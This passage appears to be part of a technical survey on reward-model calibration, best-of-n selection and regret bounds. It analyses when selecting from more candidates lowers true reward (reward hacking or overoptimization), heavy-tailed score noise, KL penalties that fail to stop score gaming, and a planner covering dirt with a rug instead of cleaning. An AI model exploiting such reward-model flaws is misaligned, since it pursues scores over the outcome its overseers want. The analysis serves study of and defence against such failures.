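and grows at the same rate in n as the third bound above. They also construct cases in which the regret really does grow this fast, apart from logarithmic factors. The damage in those cases comes from overrated responses so rare that only a large sample is likely to contain one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) has a regret bound that grows with the largest error instead, like the first bound.

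The regret bounds from Huang and colleagues use the error between each response's score and its own true reward, while e(u) compares a score with the average true reward of all responses at that score. For the constant score of 0.35 from the first section, e(u) is zero at every rank. But each response is either right or wrong, so the root-mean-square error against individual responses is about 0.48. A guarantee of low regret therefore needs scores that are accurate for individual responses.

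Ranking accuracy, the usual benchmark for reward models, can't replace either measure of error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model can order every pair of responses correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. For example, adding 10 to every true reward creates a large squared error without changing the order. The paper also proves that a small squared error doesn't guarantee a small ranking error. Tiny errors can reverse the order of two responses that are nearly equal in quality.

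### A faulty top one per cent

Suppose a reward model is exact for 99% of the responses to a prompt and overestimates the top 1% by 0.5. Its ECE is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which most engineers would consider excellent. The winner of n samples comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so the model overestimates the winner's reward by 0.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) on average.

| n | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Prediction gap | Bound from largest error | Bound from average error | Bound from root-mean-square error |
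|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 0.57 |

The average error gives the tightest bound when n is small, the root-mean-square error at n = 64, and the largest error at n = 256.

This is also the worst possible arrangement for a reward model with an ECE of 0.005 and no error above 0.5. The density rises with rank, so the most harmful way to spend a fixed amount of error is to put the largest allowed error on the highest ranks until the amount runs out. In general, if the ECE is α and the largest error is c, the gap is at most

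$$c\left(1 - (1 - \alpha/c)^n\right).$$

An engineer who knows both numbers should use this bound, since it is never worse than the first two.

The prediction gap depends far more on the fault's position than on its contribution to ECE. If the faulty 1% lay at the median instead, the ECE would still be 0.005, but the gap at n = 16 would be about two millionths. If it lay between the 90th and 91st percentiles, the gap would rise to 0.02 at around n = 10 and then fall to 0.0006 by n = 64. A narrow bin at rank u has the most influence when n is about 1/(1 − u). At larger n, the winners mostly come from higher ranks, so the fault's effect shrinks toward zero.

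Ordinary bins can be too wide to isolate the faulty 1%. With ten bins of equal size, the top bin has a gap of only 0.05, because a tenth of its responses are overrated. Binned ECE is still correct at 0.005, since no errors cancel. But at n = 64, the weighted sum of bin gaps is 0.05, while the real gap is 0.24. The difference comes from selection within the top bin.

If only a reward model's average error is known, that error must be very small for the bounds to be useful. To guarantee a prediction gap of at most 0.05 at n = 64, the second bound requires an ECE below 0.0008 and the third requires a root-mean-square error below 0.009. Measuring the error among the top-ranked responses directly is more practical. A thousand labelled responses to one prompt include about ten from the top 1%, which is enough to detect an overestimate of 0.5 but not one of 0.1.

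### What a test with a small n can miss

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for the true reward obtained, which they call the invisible-tails lemma. Take two response curves that agree everywhere except in the top fraction d of ranks. The true rewards that best-of-n obtains under the two curves differ by at most

$$\big(1 - (1-d)^n\big) \times \text{the range of the true reward},$$

which is at most n × d times the range. The curves give different results only when the winner comes from the top fraction, and then by no more than the full range. If the curves differ by a constant c throughout that fraction, the results differ by exactly c(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ).

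This is the same formula as for the faulty top bin, because the prediction gap and the true reward obtained are both averages over the winner's rank. If the top 1% is overrated only because its scores are too high, the prediction gap grows but best-of-n still obtains the same true reward. If the top 1% is overrated because its responses are bad, with true rewards 0.5 below their scores, the true reward obtained at n = 64 is 0.24 lower than it would be if the scores at those ranks were accurate. Whether the true reward then falls as n grows depends on the shape of the response curve.

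By the lemma, a change in the top 0.1% of ranks can alter the result of best-of-16 by at most 1.6% of the reward range, but the result of best-of-1,000 by up to 63%. A team that tests its reward model with 16 responses per prompt therefore learns very little about how the model would perform with 1,000.

The same limit applies to rare faults that occur at random. Suppose a reward model mis-scores one response in a thousand, and compare it on the same candidates with a version that lacks this fault. If none of the n candidates is mis-scored, both versions pick the same winner. The probability of at least one mis-scored candidate is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so the fault can change the average true reward of the winner by at most that fraction of the reward's range. Gui and colleagues assume nothing about the faulty scores in their proof.

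A large pool of labelled responses doesn't fully solve the problem either. When best-of-n is estimated by drawing n responses from a pool of K, the top response in the pool wins with probability n/K. An estimate for n = 64 from 256 responses therefore gives one response per prompt a quarter of the weight. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but the estimate for a single prompt remains noisy.

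### Acting on a score above a threshold

Best-of-n compares scores with each other, so an error that is the same for every response doesn't change which one wins. But many systems also compare the winner's score with a fixed threshold, for instance to decide whether to show the response to a user, and the same error can then lead to a bad decision.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) studies this problem in medicine. A model predicts each patient's risk, and a doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold. For a calibrated model, the ideal threshold t* depends on how much treatment helps a patient who needs it and how much it harms one who doesn't. If the benefit is 19 times the harm, t* is 5%, because the expected benefit and harm are equal at that risk.

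They define regret as the difference between the result of the best threshold in hindsight and that of the threshold the doctor used. With a calibrated model, using t* gives zero regret. For a miscalibrated model, they assume the doctor knows only that the calibration error is at most α, and look for the threshold with the lowest worst-case regret over all models and patient populations consistent with that bound.

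Suppose the error is at most 0.08 at every predicted risk. If the doctor uses the 5% threshold, the worst case is a group of patients with a predicted risk of 5% and a true risk of 13%. The doctor doesn't treat them, and the regret per patient is 0.13 × 19 − 0.87 × 1 = 1.6, measured in units of the harm from one unnecessary treatment. At a threshold of 2%, the worst untreated group has a true risk of 10% and a regret of 1.0. The worst group treated unnecessarily has a true risk of zero and also a regret of 1.0. Lowering the threshold further would leave the regret from overtreatment at 1.0, its maximum, so it wouldn't reduce the overall worst case. The best threshold is therefore 2%.

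For a maximum calibration error of α, with α below 0.5, Rothblum and Yona's general solution is

$$\hat t = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; 2t^* - \alpha) & \text{if } t^* < \alpha \\ t^* & \text{if } \alpha \le t^* \le 1-\alpha \\ \min(1,\; 2t^* - (1-\alpha)) & \text{if } t^* > 1-\alpha. \end{cases}$$

The threshold moves only when one mistake is much worse than the other, and it moves to make the worse mistake rarer. In the middle range, the doctor should keep t*, and the worst-case regret is α divided by the smaller of t* and 1 − t*. For an error of α = 0.08, the worst-case regret is 0.16 when t* is 0.5 and 0.8 when t* is 0.1.

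If the doctor knows only the ECE, the shift is usually larger, because a few errors can be very large even when the average error is low. In the example with t* at 5%, an ECE of 0.08 moves the best threshold to zero, so the doctor should treat everyone.

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom had died within six months. The logistic regression they fitted to predict death was well calibrated overall. Over 100 random splits of the data, the threshold based on ECE improved the results slightly, while the one based on the maximum error often made them worse. The maximum error came from the few patients with high predicted risks, but adjusting the threshold for it also changed decisions about low-risk patients, for whom the model worked well.

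Their approach helped more when calibration was very poor. With little training data, the cautious thresholds improved decisions, but with more data, assuming too large an error made decisions worse. The model was much less well calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen before or at admission. For these patients, acting on its predictions at t* was sometimes worse than ignoring the model, and a threshold based on an ECE of 0.2 almost eliminated this harm.

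A system that applies a threshold to the winner of best-of-n should likewise use the calibration error among winners. The three bounds apply to this error too, since their derivations use only the absolute size of e(u). For the reward model with the faulty top 1%, the ECE is 0.005 among all responses but 0.24 among the winners of best-of-64. If the ideal threshold for showing an answer is 0.9, Rothblum and Yona's rule leaves it at 0.9 for an ECE of 0.005 but raises it to 1 for an ECE of 0.24, so the system would show no answers. That threshold is too high here, because the rule has to work for every reward model with that ECE. An engineer who knows that the errors lie in the top 1% can correct those scores and keep the threshold at 0.9.

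## When does choosing from more candidates make the result worse?

Drawing more candidates lowers the true reward of the chosen response only when the highest-scoring responses are worse than some that rank below them. A prediction gap alone doesn't cause this decline, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

### True reward depends only on ranks

Let V(n) be the mean true reward of the winner of n candidates for one prompt. It is the average of the response curve Q(u), weighted by the density of the winner's rank from the previous section:

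$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed the order-statistic framework behind this formula, and Gui and colleagues build on it.

The scores don't appear in the formula, so recalibrating them without reordering the responses leaves V(n) unchanged. As n grows, V(n) approaches the response curve's value at the top rank.

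The formula also holds for an average over many prompts if the ranks are computed within each prompt and Q is the average of the prompts' response curves.

### What one more candidate adds

A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner. It then adds whatever the response curve gains, or loses, between the old winner's rank and its own. The current winner is below rank u with probability $u^n$, and the newcomer is above it with probability 1 − u, so

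$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

Here dQ(u) is the change in the response curve at rank u, positive where the curve rises and negative where it falls. The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is greatest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding a seventeenth candidate to 16 depends mostly on how the curve changes around rank 0.94.

Adding candidates can lower the average result, V(n), only if the response curve, Q(u), falls somewhere. Otherwise, every term in this integral is zero or positive. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that V(n) never has more turning points than Q(u), though it can have fewer.

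If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one helps either. To prove this, we can divide the gain from one more candidate by $u_*^n$, where $u_*$ is the rank of the peak. After this division, the gains from ranks below the peak shrink as n grows, and the losses from ranks above it grow. An engineer can therefore stop at the first n where the gain is zero or negative. Such an n exists if the curve falls strictly over the top ranks.

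Suppose that, in the previous section's example of a faulty top 1%, the true reward equals the rank up to 0.99, but responses above that rank are worth only 0.5.

| n | 1 | 4 | 14 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward of the winner | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The true reward peaks at n = 14, and by n = 256 most of the benefit of selection is gone, even though only one response in a hundred is worse than its rank suggests.

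A dip in the middle of the response curve may not make the result worse at any n. Suppose responses are worth 0.2 up to rank 0.4, 0.1 from there to rank 0.5, and 0.8 above that. The curve falls once and then rises, but V(n) rises at every n because the large gain at rank 0.5 always outweighs the small loss at rank 0.4.

#### How many peaks are possible?

Khalaf and colleagues call the n after which the true reward declines the hacking threshold. They find it by setting the derivative of V(n) to zero:

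$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0.$$

Increasing $n$ makes selection less likely to return a response ranked below $e^{-1/n}$ and more likely to return one ranked above it. The result stops improving when the higher-ranked responses are no longer better, on average, than the ones they replace.

They also state that V(n) is either monotone or has exactly one turning point for every bounded true reward. This leaves four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and steady decline. As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose that responses between ranks 0.3 and 0.9, and those above 0.999, are right, and all others are wrong. Then

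$$V(n) = 0.9^n - 0.3^n + 1 - 0.999^n,$$

which rises from 0.60 at n = 1 to 0.72 at n = 2, falls to about 0.05 at n = 45, and climbs back to 0.99 by n = 5,000. The proof applies a theorem about the sign changes of a fixed function to a function that itself changes with n. The result does hold for response curves with at most one turn, which is the case that Gui and colleagues prove.

A curve averaged over prompts can easily have more than one peak, even if each prompt's own curve has only one. If easy prompts peak at a low rank and hard prompts at a high one, the average may rise and fall twice. Stopping at the first decline in the average could then be too early.

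### A checker that says only pass or fail

Some reward models give only two scores. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. A checker wrongly passes 10% of the incorrect answers (false positives) and wrongly fails 20% of the correct ones (false negatives). The overall pass rate is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.$$

Of the answers that pass, 0.24/0.31, or 77%, are correct. Of those that fail, 0.06/0.69, or 9%, are correct. Best-of-n picks at random among the passing answers if there are any, and otherwise among the failing ones, so

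$$V(n) = 0.774 \times (1 - 0.69^n) + 0.087 \times 0.69^n.$$

| n | Accuracy with this checker | Accuracy with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.77 | above 0.99 |

The response curve is a single upward step at rank 0.69, so adding candidates never lowers accuracy. Accuracy also never exceeds 0.77, because once at least one answer passes, more candidates don't help the checker distinguish correct answers that pass from incorrect ones.

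False positives limit this ceiling more than false negatives do. Eliminating the false negatives would raise it only to 0.81, while halving the false positives would raise it to 0.87. A lower base rate also lowers the ceiling. If the language model is right only 5% of the time on a harder question and the checker's error rates stay the same, the ceiling drops to 0.30.

Calibrating the checker doesn't remove the ceiling. If the checker outputs 0.774 for a pass and 0.087 for a fail, it is perfectly calibrated on this prompt and its prediction gap is zero at every n. But with 16 candidates, the answer it selects still has a regret of about 0.22 compared with the best answer in the sample.

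### Three kinds of noise

When scores vary continuously, the long-run result depends on how often very large errors occur. Gui and colleagues study scores of the form S = R + noise, where R is bounded and the noise is independent of it. For answers that are right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0), Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)},$$

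where p is the density of the noise. A right answer needs noise of s − 1 to reach a score of s, while a wrong answer needs noise of s. The score is good evidence of a right answer only if the smaller error is much more likely than the larger one.

The next table shows the probability that an answer with a given score is right, using a base rate of 0.3. It covers three noise distributions: a standard normal, a Laplace with scale 1 (whose tails fall off exponentially), and a Student-t with three degrees of freedom (whose tails are heavy).

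| Score | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

With Gaussian noise, an error of 20 is hundreds of millions of times rarer than an error of 19, so a score of 20 almost certainly belongs to a right answer. With Laplace noise, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor of e, about 2.72, so all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence that the answer is right. With Student-t noise, errors of 19 and 20 are almost equally likely, so a score of 20 is very weak evidence about whether the answer is right. With this noise, the chance of a right answer peaks at a score of about 2.3 and then falls back towards the base rate as the score rises.

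The general result uses the slope of −log p far out in the tail. If this slope approaches λ, the true reward of best-of-n approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,e^{\lambda R}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]},$$

an average that gives more weight to better responses when λ is larger. For Gaussian noise λ is infinite and the limit is the highest possible reward. For Laplace noise with scale b it is 1/b, which gives a plateau between the average and the maximum. For heavy-tailed noise λ is zero, so the limit is the average reward of the base policy. In this last case, if any n beats random choice, some finite n is the best.

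The speed of approach to these limits depends on the noise distribution. With Gaussian noise and a uniformly distributed true reward, the shortfall from the maximum shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so halving it eventually requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. With Laplace noise, the distance to the plateau shrinks geometrically, so there is soon little reason to draw more samples.

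For heavy-tailed noise, the best n depends mostly on how heavy the tail is. Gui and colleagues calculate the best n for equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It is 5 for Student-t noise with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the noise hardly changes these values.

They also simulated selection from up to n = 512 candidates. With Student-t noise of between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward peaked and then declined as n grew, at every correlation they tried between scores and true rewards, from 0.5 to 0.95. A higher correlation made the decline later and smaller but didn't prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at n = 512, although the theory predicts an eventual decline in that case too.

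Even a small amount of heavy-tailed noise is enough to bring the true reward of the selected response back to the average. If the noise is Gaussian for 99.9% of responses and heavy-tailed for the rest, the rare large errors account for almost all of the highest scores once n is large enough. So even if the true reward rises up to some n, it may still fall at a larger n.

Gui and colleagues show that, in this additive setting, the response curve never falls if the logarithm of the noise density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace noise. This holds whatever the distribution of true rewards. For any other noise density of the kind they consider, some two-valued true reward makes the curve fall somewhere. To tell which case applies, they suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect responses that score above s. As s increases, the plot's downward slope approaches λ, so the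 plot keeps getting steeper for Gaussian noise, becomes straight for Laplace noise and flattens out for heavy-tailed noise.

### When bad responses have the noisiest scores

The reassuring result for Gaussian noise holds only if the noise is equally large for all responses. A reward model may well be less reliable on bad responses, for instance because they are more varied or less like its training data.

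Suppose half of the answers are right, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. The reward model still ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one 67% of the time, and best-of-2 raises accuracy from 50% to 59%.

At the top of the ranking, however, the wider spread of the wrong answers matters more than their lower mean. A score of 4 is three standard deviations above the mean for right answers, and 0.13% of them exceed it, while for wrong answers it is only two standard deviations above the mean, and 2.3% exceed it. Only about 6% of the answers that score above 4 are right. With 256 candidates, the winner scores above 4 more than 95% of the time, and accuracy is below 0.18. As n grows further, accuracy approaches zero.

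Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normal noise whose standard deviation depends on the true reward. As the number of candidates grows, the true reward of the selected response approaches the level with the largest standard deviation, provided there is only one such level. If that level is below the average, best-of-n eventually does worse than random choice. If the best responses are the noisiest, selection approaches the best reward.

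In their simulations, the noise shrank as the true reward rose. As n grew, the true reward of the chosen candidate clearly peaked and then declined in four of six settings. In the worst of these, it fell by 1.94 on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73 and ended below the result of choosing at random. One setting with a decline had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, so a reward model that ranks well on average can still give a bad result at large n.

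### Unbounded rewards and the effect of a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion about heavy tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. They allow true rewards to be unbounded, and they consider all responses that score above a threshold t, as t grows, instead of taking the best of n.

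When the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward above the threshold returns to that of the base policy as the threshold rises. The average instead grows without limit if the error is independent, its tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit. The normal example with 16 responses in the second section meets these conditions. Laplace noise doesn't, because its tail falls exactly exponentially.

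Kwa and colleagues also study RLHF, which usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained and base policies. KL divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the trained policy's responses. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

When the score has a heavy tail, a KL penalty can provably fail to stop a policy from raising its score without improving the true reward. Suppose a policy produces responses with scores above 1,000 in 0.5% of cases and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Those responses add at least 5 to its average score. If the score threshold rises and the share of such responses falls in proportion, the gain remains, but the KL divergence approaches zero because extreme scores under a heavy tail are not rare enough to keep it large. Almost all of the policy's responses are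 the same as before, so its average true reward hardly changes if the true reward has a light tail.

This result shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce them. The scores of the open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, but other researchers had already observed true reward falling under optimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on response quality, which would make the independence assumption false.

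One of their examples shows that unbiased errors are not enough. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for true rewards between −1 and 1, and zero for all others, so the score is right on average at every true reward. But very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, because a large error there is far more likely than an exceptional true reward. Selection therefore never gets past a true reward of about 1, although much better responses exist. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because responses near the upper end of the noisy group need the smallest errors to reach a high score.)

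### What a guarantee of low regret requires

Huang and colleagues ask what follows from the reward model's mean squared error alone, without assuming a specific form for the errors as the noise models do. For one prompt, ε² is the average of (S − R)² over the base policy's responses. They measure regret against a comparator policy π*, which can be any policy with a high true reward.

Their results depend on coverage, which measures how well the base policy represents the comparator's responses:

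$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right].$$

C is the average density ratio over the comparator's responses, and a smaller C means better coverage. If the comparator samples from the best 1% of the base policy's responses, in the same proportions as the base policy, then C = 100.

Their lower bound applies to every selection method that samples from the base policy and uses the reward model's scores. For any such method, and any value of C from 16 up to the largest one possible for the prompt, there is a case with coverage at most C and mean squared error at most ε² in which the regret is at least

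$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With C = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the worst case over true rewards and reward models is 0.25. A particular reward model with the same error can do much better.

The guarantee for best-of-n assumes that the n candidates are independent draws from the base policy, that scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$ of at least 1, and that ε² is at most 1. If n is also at least a constant times $C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, then, up to a constant factor,

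$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As the previous section explained, the first term falls with n and the second rises. The best n balances the two and gives a regret of order

$$\big(R_{\max}\, C\, \varepsilon^2 \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)\big)^{1/3}.$$

This is worse than the lower bound when ε is small. If C and $R_{\max}$ are fixed, the regret shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of ε, which for ε = 0.001 means 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general, even with the ideal n. Their more cautious "pessimistic" selection rule matches the lower bound up to constants.

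Best-of-n does reach the faster rate under a stronger condition. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest density ratio between the comparator and the base policy, instead of the average one. With n of order $C_\infty \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C_\infty\, \varepsilon^2 \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}.$$

$C_\infty$ can be enormous even when $C$ is small, because a single response that the comparator strongly favours is enough to make $C_\infty$ large.

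#### Why calibration alone can't bound regret

Write π̂ for the policy that returns the winner of best-of-n. Its regret splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R - S]}_{\text{comparator underrated}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[S] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[S]}_{\text{difference in scores}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[S - R]}_{\text{prediction gap}}.$$

If the reward model is calibrated on the prompt, the last part is zero. The middle part is zero or negative once n is large enough for the winner's average score to match the comparator's. The first part is how much the reward model underrates the comparator's responses. Calibration doesn't control this part, because a calibrated score is right on average among all responses with that score, but the comparator may produce only the best of them.

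Squared error does control the first part. Rewriting the average over the comparator's responses as a weighted average over the base policy's, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R - S] \;\le\; \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The calibrated pass/fail checker illustrates all three parts of the regret. The comparator returns only correct answers, in the proportions in which the base policy produces them. Their average score is 0.8 × 0.774 + 0.2 × 0.087 = 0.64, but their true value is 1, so the checker underrates them by 0.36, which is the first part. For large n, the winner's average score is 0.77, so the middle part is −0.14. The third part, the prediction gap, is zero, so the regret is about 0.23. The checker's mean squared error is 0.109 and C is 1/0.3, or 3.3, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the first part is 0.60.

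In the first section's decomposition of squared error, all of that 0.109 is uncertainty that the scores don't resolve. Recalibration can't reduce it, so a better checker would have to give different scores to right and wrong answers that now receive the same score.

A small squared error is sufficient for low regret but not necessary. A reward model with a large squared error can still rank every response correctly, so a bound based on squared error can be far higher than the actual regret.

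### Perfect ranking is enough for best-of-n but not for training

If a reward model ranks all responses to a prompt in the order of their true rewards, best-of-n always returns the best candidate in the sample. The size of the score differences doesn't matter, so scores of 0.501 for right answers and 0.499 for wrong ones work as well as 0.9 and 0.1.

For reinforcement learning, by contrast, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that perfect ranking does not make a reward model optimal. Training raises a response's probability according to how far its score is above the policy's current average, so the size of the score differences matters.

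A prompt with one right and one wrong answer makes this concrete. Let p be the current probability of the right answer and d the difference between the two scores. For a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per answer, and training without a KL penalty, p grows at a rate proportional to

$$2p^2(1-p)^2\, d.$$

With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the difference d is 0.8. With scores of 0.501 and 0.499, d is 0.002, and learning starts 400 times more slowly even though the ranking is just as correct. So in a fixed number of training steps, a reward model that misorders some responses but separates most of them widely can produce a better policy than one that ranks them all correctly but with tiny differences.

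With a KL penalty, small score differences remain a problem even if training reaches the ideal policy. For a penalty weight of β, that policy multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{d/\beta}$, where d is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. With β = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.3, the wide scores raise the probability of the right answer to more than 0.99, while the narrow ones raise it only to 0.304. Rescaling the scores would fix this example but would not change the results of best-of-n.

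## Does calibration protect a planner that acts over many steps?

Calibration protects a planner much less than it protects best-of-n. Best-of-n chooses among responses that the base policy has already produced, while a planner's actions determine which states occur. A reward model that is perfectly calibrated on past data can therefore still lead a planner to a worthless plan.

Malik and colleagues proved that a policy has the same value under a calibrated model of the dynamics (the rules that determine the next state) as under the true dynamics. This seems to contradict the claim above, but the theorem covers one policy at a time, and the model has to be calibrated on the states that policy visits.

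### A theorem about one policy

Malik and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states. An agent that takes action a in state s moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). A policy π chooses the actions, and R(s) is the reward in state s. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, with γ below 1. The value V(s) is the expected total of the discounted rewards starting from state s.

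The agent's learned model T̂ is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of all the transitions where the model gives a 30% chance of reaching state j, 30% do reach it. This definition again needs a distribution of cases. The paper's appendix uses the stationary distribution σ of the policy being evaluated, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run. If the current state follows σ, the next state does too.

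The proof starts with a lemma. Group the transitions by the probability p that the model gives to state j. Then

$$P(s'=j) = \sum_p P(s'=j \mid \hat T = p)\,P(\hat T = p) = \sum_p p\,P(\hat T = p) = \mathbb{E}[\hat T(j \mid s,a)].$$

The second equality follows from calibration, which makes the model's average probability for each state equal to that state's frequency. Any function of the next state therefore has the same average under the model as in reality.

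The value of the whole policy is V(s) averaged over σ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[V(s)] = \mathbb{E}_\sigma[R(s)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

By the lemma, drawing s′ from the model instead of the true dynamics leaves the last term unchanged.

As published, the proof has a gap. It replaces the true dynamics for a single step and keeps the true V for the next state, but an agent that plans with the model has only the model's own values, V̂. The gap is easy to close. The lemma implies that σ is also a stationary distribution of the model, so averaging the model's values over σ gives

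$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[\hat V] = \mathbb{E}_\sigma[R] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma[\hat V], \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\sigma[\hat V] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\sigma[R]}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same calculation with the true dynamics gives the same number.

This version of the proof also shows that the theorem guarantees little. The value in question is the policy's average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, which an engineer could calculate from a log of the policy's rewards without a model of the dynamics.

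The values of individual states can still be wrong, and a planner needs them because it starts from one particular state. Suppose a policy spends half of its time in a good state with a reward of 1 and half in a bad state with a reward of 0, and stays where it is 90% of the time. A model that always gives each state a 0.5 probability of coming next is calibrated on this policy. With γ = 0.9, the average value is 5 under both the model and the true dynamics. But the true values of the good and bad states are 6.8 and 3.2, while the model's are 5.5 and 4.5. *DROMO* (2021), a paper on learning policies from fixed datasets, therefore overstates the theorem when it calls the two sets of values "pointwise equal".

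### Comparing policies with a model that ignores the action

A dynamics model that gives every transition the same average probability can, like a constant score, be calibrated but useless, as Malik and colleagues themselves warn. The problem is most serious when a planner compares policies. Suppose that, from either state, action L leads to the good state 90% of the time and action R only 10%. The policy that collected the data chose each action half the time. A model that ignores the action and always gives the good state a probability of 0.5 is calibrated on these data.

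| Policy | Reward per step under the model | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| L and R equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always L | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Always R | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The model is accurate for the policy that collected the data, as the theorem guarantees. But it gives a planner no basis for choosing L over R, and a planner that chooses R has a regret of 0.8 per step.

A model calibrated separately on the stationary distribution of every candidate policy would predict all three averages correctly. Checking that calibration would require data from every candidate, and people use planners largely to avoid trying every policy.

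### Calibrated rewards and a worthless plan

A learned reward model can cause the same problem even if the planner predicts the result of every action correctly. Suppose state A has a true reward of 1 and state B has a true reward of 0. They are equally common in the data, and the reward model gives both a score of 0.5. A third state, Z, has a true reward of 0 and a score of 0. The reward model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. The planner can choose between two ten-step plans.

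| Plan | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A nine times and Z once | 4.5 | 9 |
| Visit B ten times | 5 | 0 |

The planner chooses to visit B ten times. The prediction gap is 5, the true reward obtained is 0 and the regret is 9. Recalibration can't help, because A and B have the same score and any function of the score gives them the same value.

A short calculation explains why best-of-n avoids this failure. Let w be the density ratio of a state under the plan relative to the data, and suppose that the data include every state the plan visits. The prediction gap per step is then the average of w(S − R) over the data. With calibrated scores, S − R averages zero at each score, which leaves only a covariance:

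$$\mathbb{E}[w\,(S-R)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(w, R \mid S)\big].$$

In best-of-n on one prompt, the density ratio of a response depends only on its score, so the covariance is zero among responses with the same score. Selection makes high scores more common but keeps the mix of good and bad responses at each score the same as in the base policy.

A plan can change that mix. If A and B each make up 40% of the data, the plan that visits only B raises B's frequency by a factor of 2.5 and lowers A's to zero. The covariance at a score of 0.5 is −0.625. Since 80% of the data have this score, the gap is 0.5 per step, or 5 in total.

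Whether the planner overestimates or underestimates its reward depends on which of the equally scored states are easier to reach repeatedly. If B were worth 1 and A were worth 0, it would choose the same plan, predict 5 and receive 10. In some tasks, the bad states are probably easier to reach. For example, a planner will lay a rug over dirt instead of cleaning the floor if the reward model scores both results the same and laying the rug takes fewer steps.

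### Sampling action sequences and keeping the best

Some planners sample n action sequences from a base policy, predict the total reward of each and carry out the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-n with whole sequences as the candidates, so the prediction gap is zero if the sequences are independent draws from the same starting state and their predicted totals are calibrated.

Calibrated scores for individual steps don't guarantee a calibrated total for a plan. Suppose the base policy has a 10/19 probability of following the plan that visits A and a 9/19 probability of following the plan that visits B. A and B then occur equally often, and the score of every step is calibrated.

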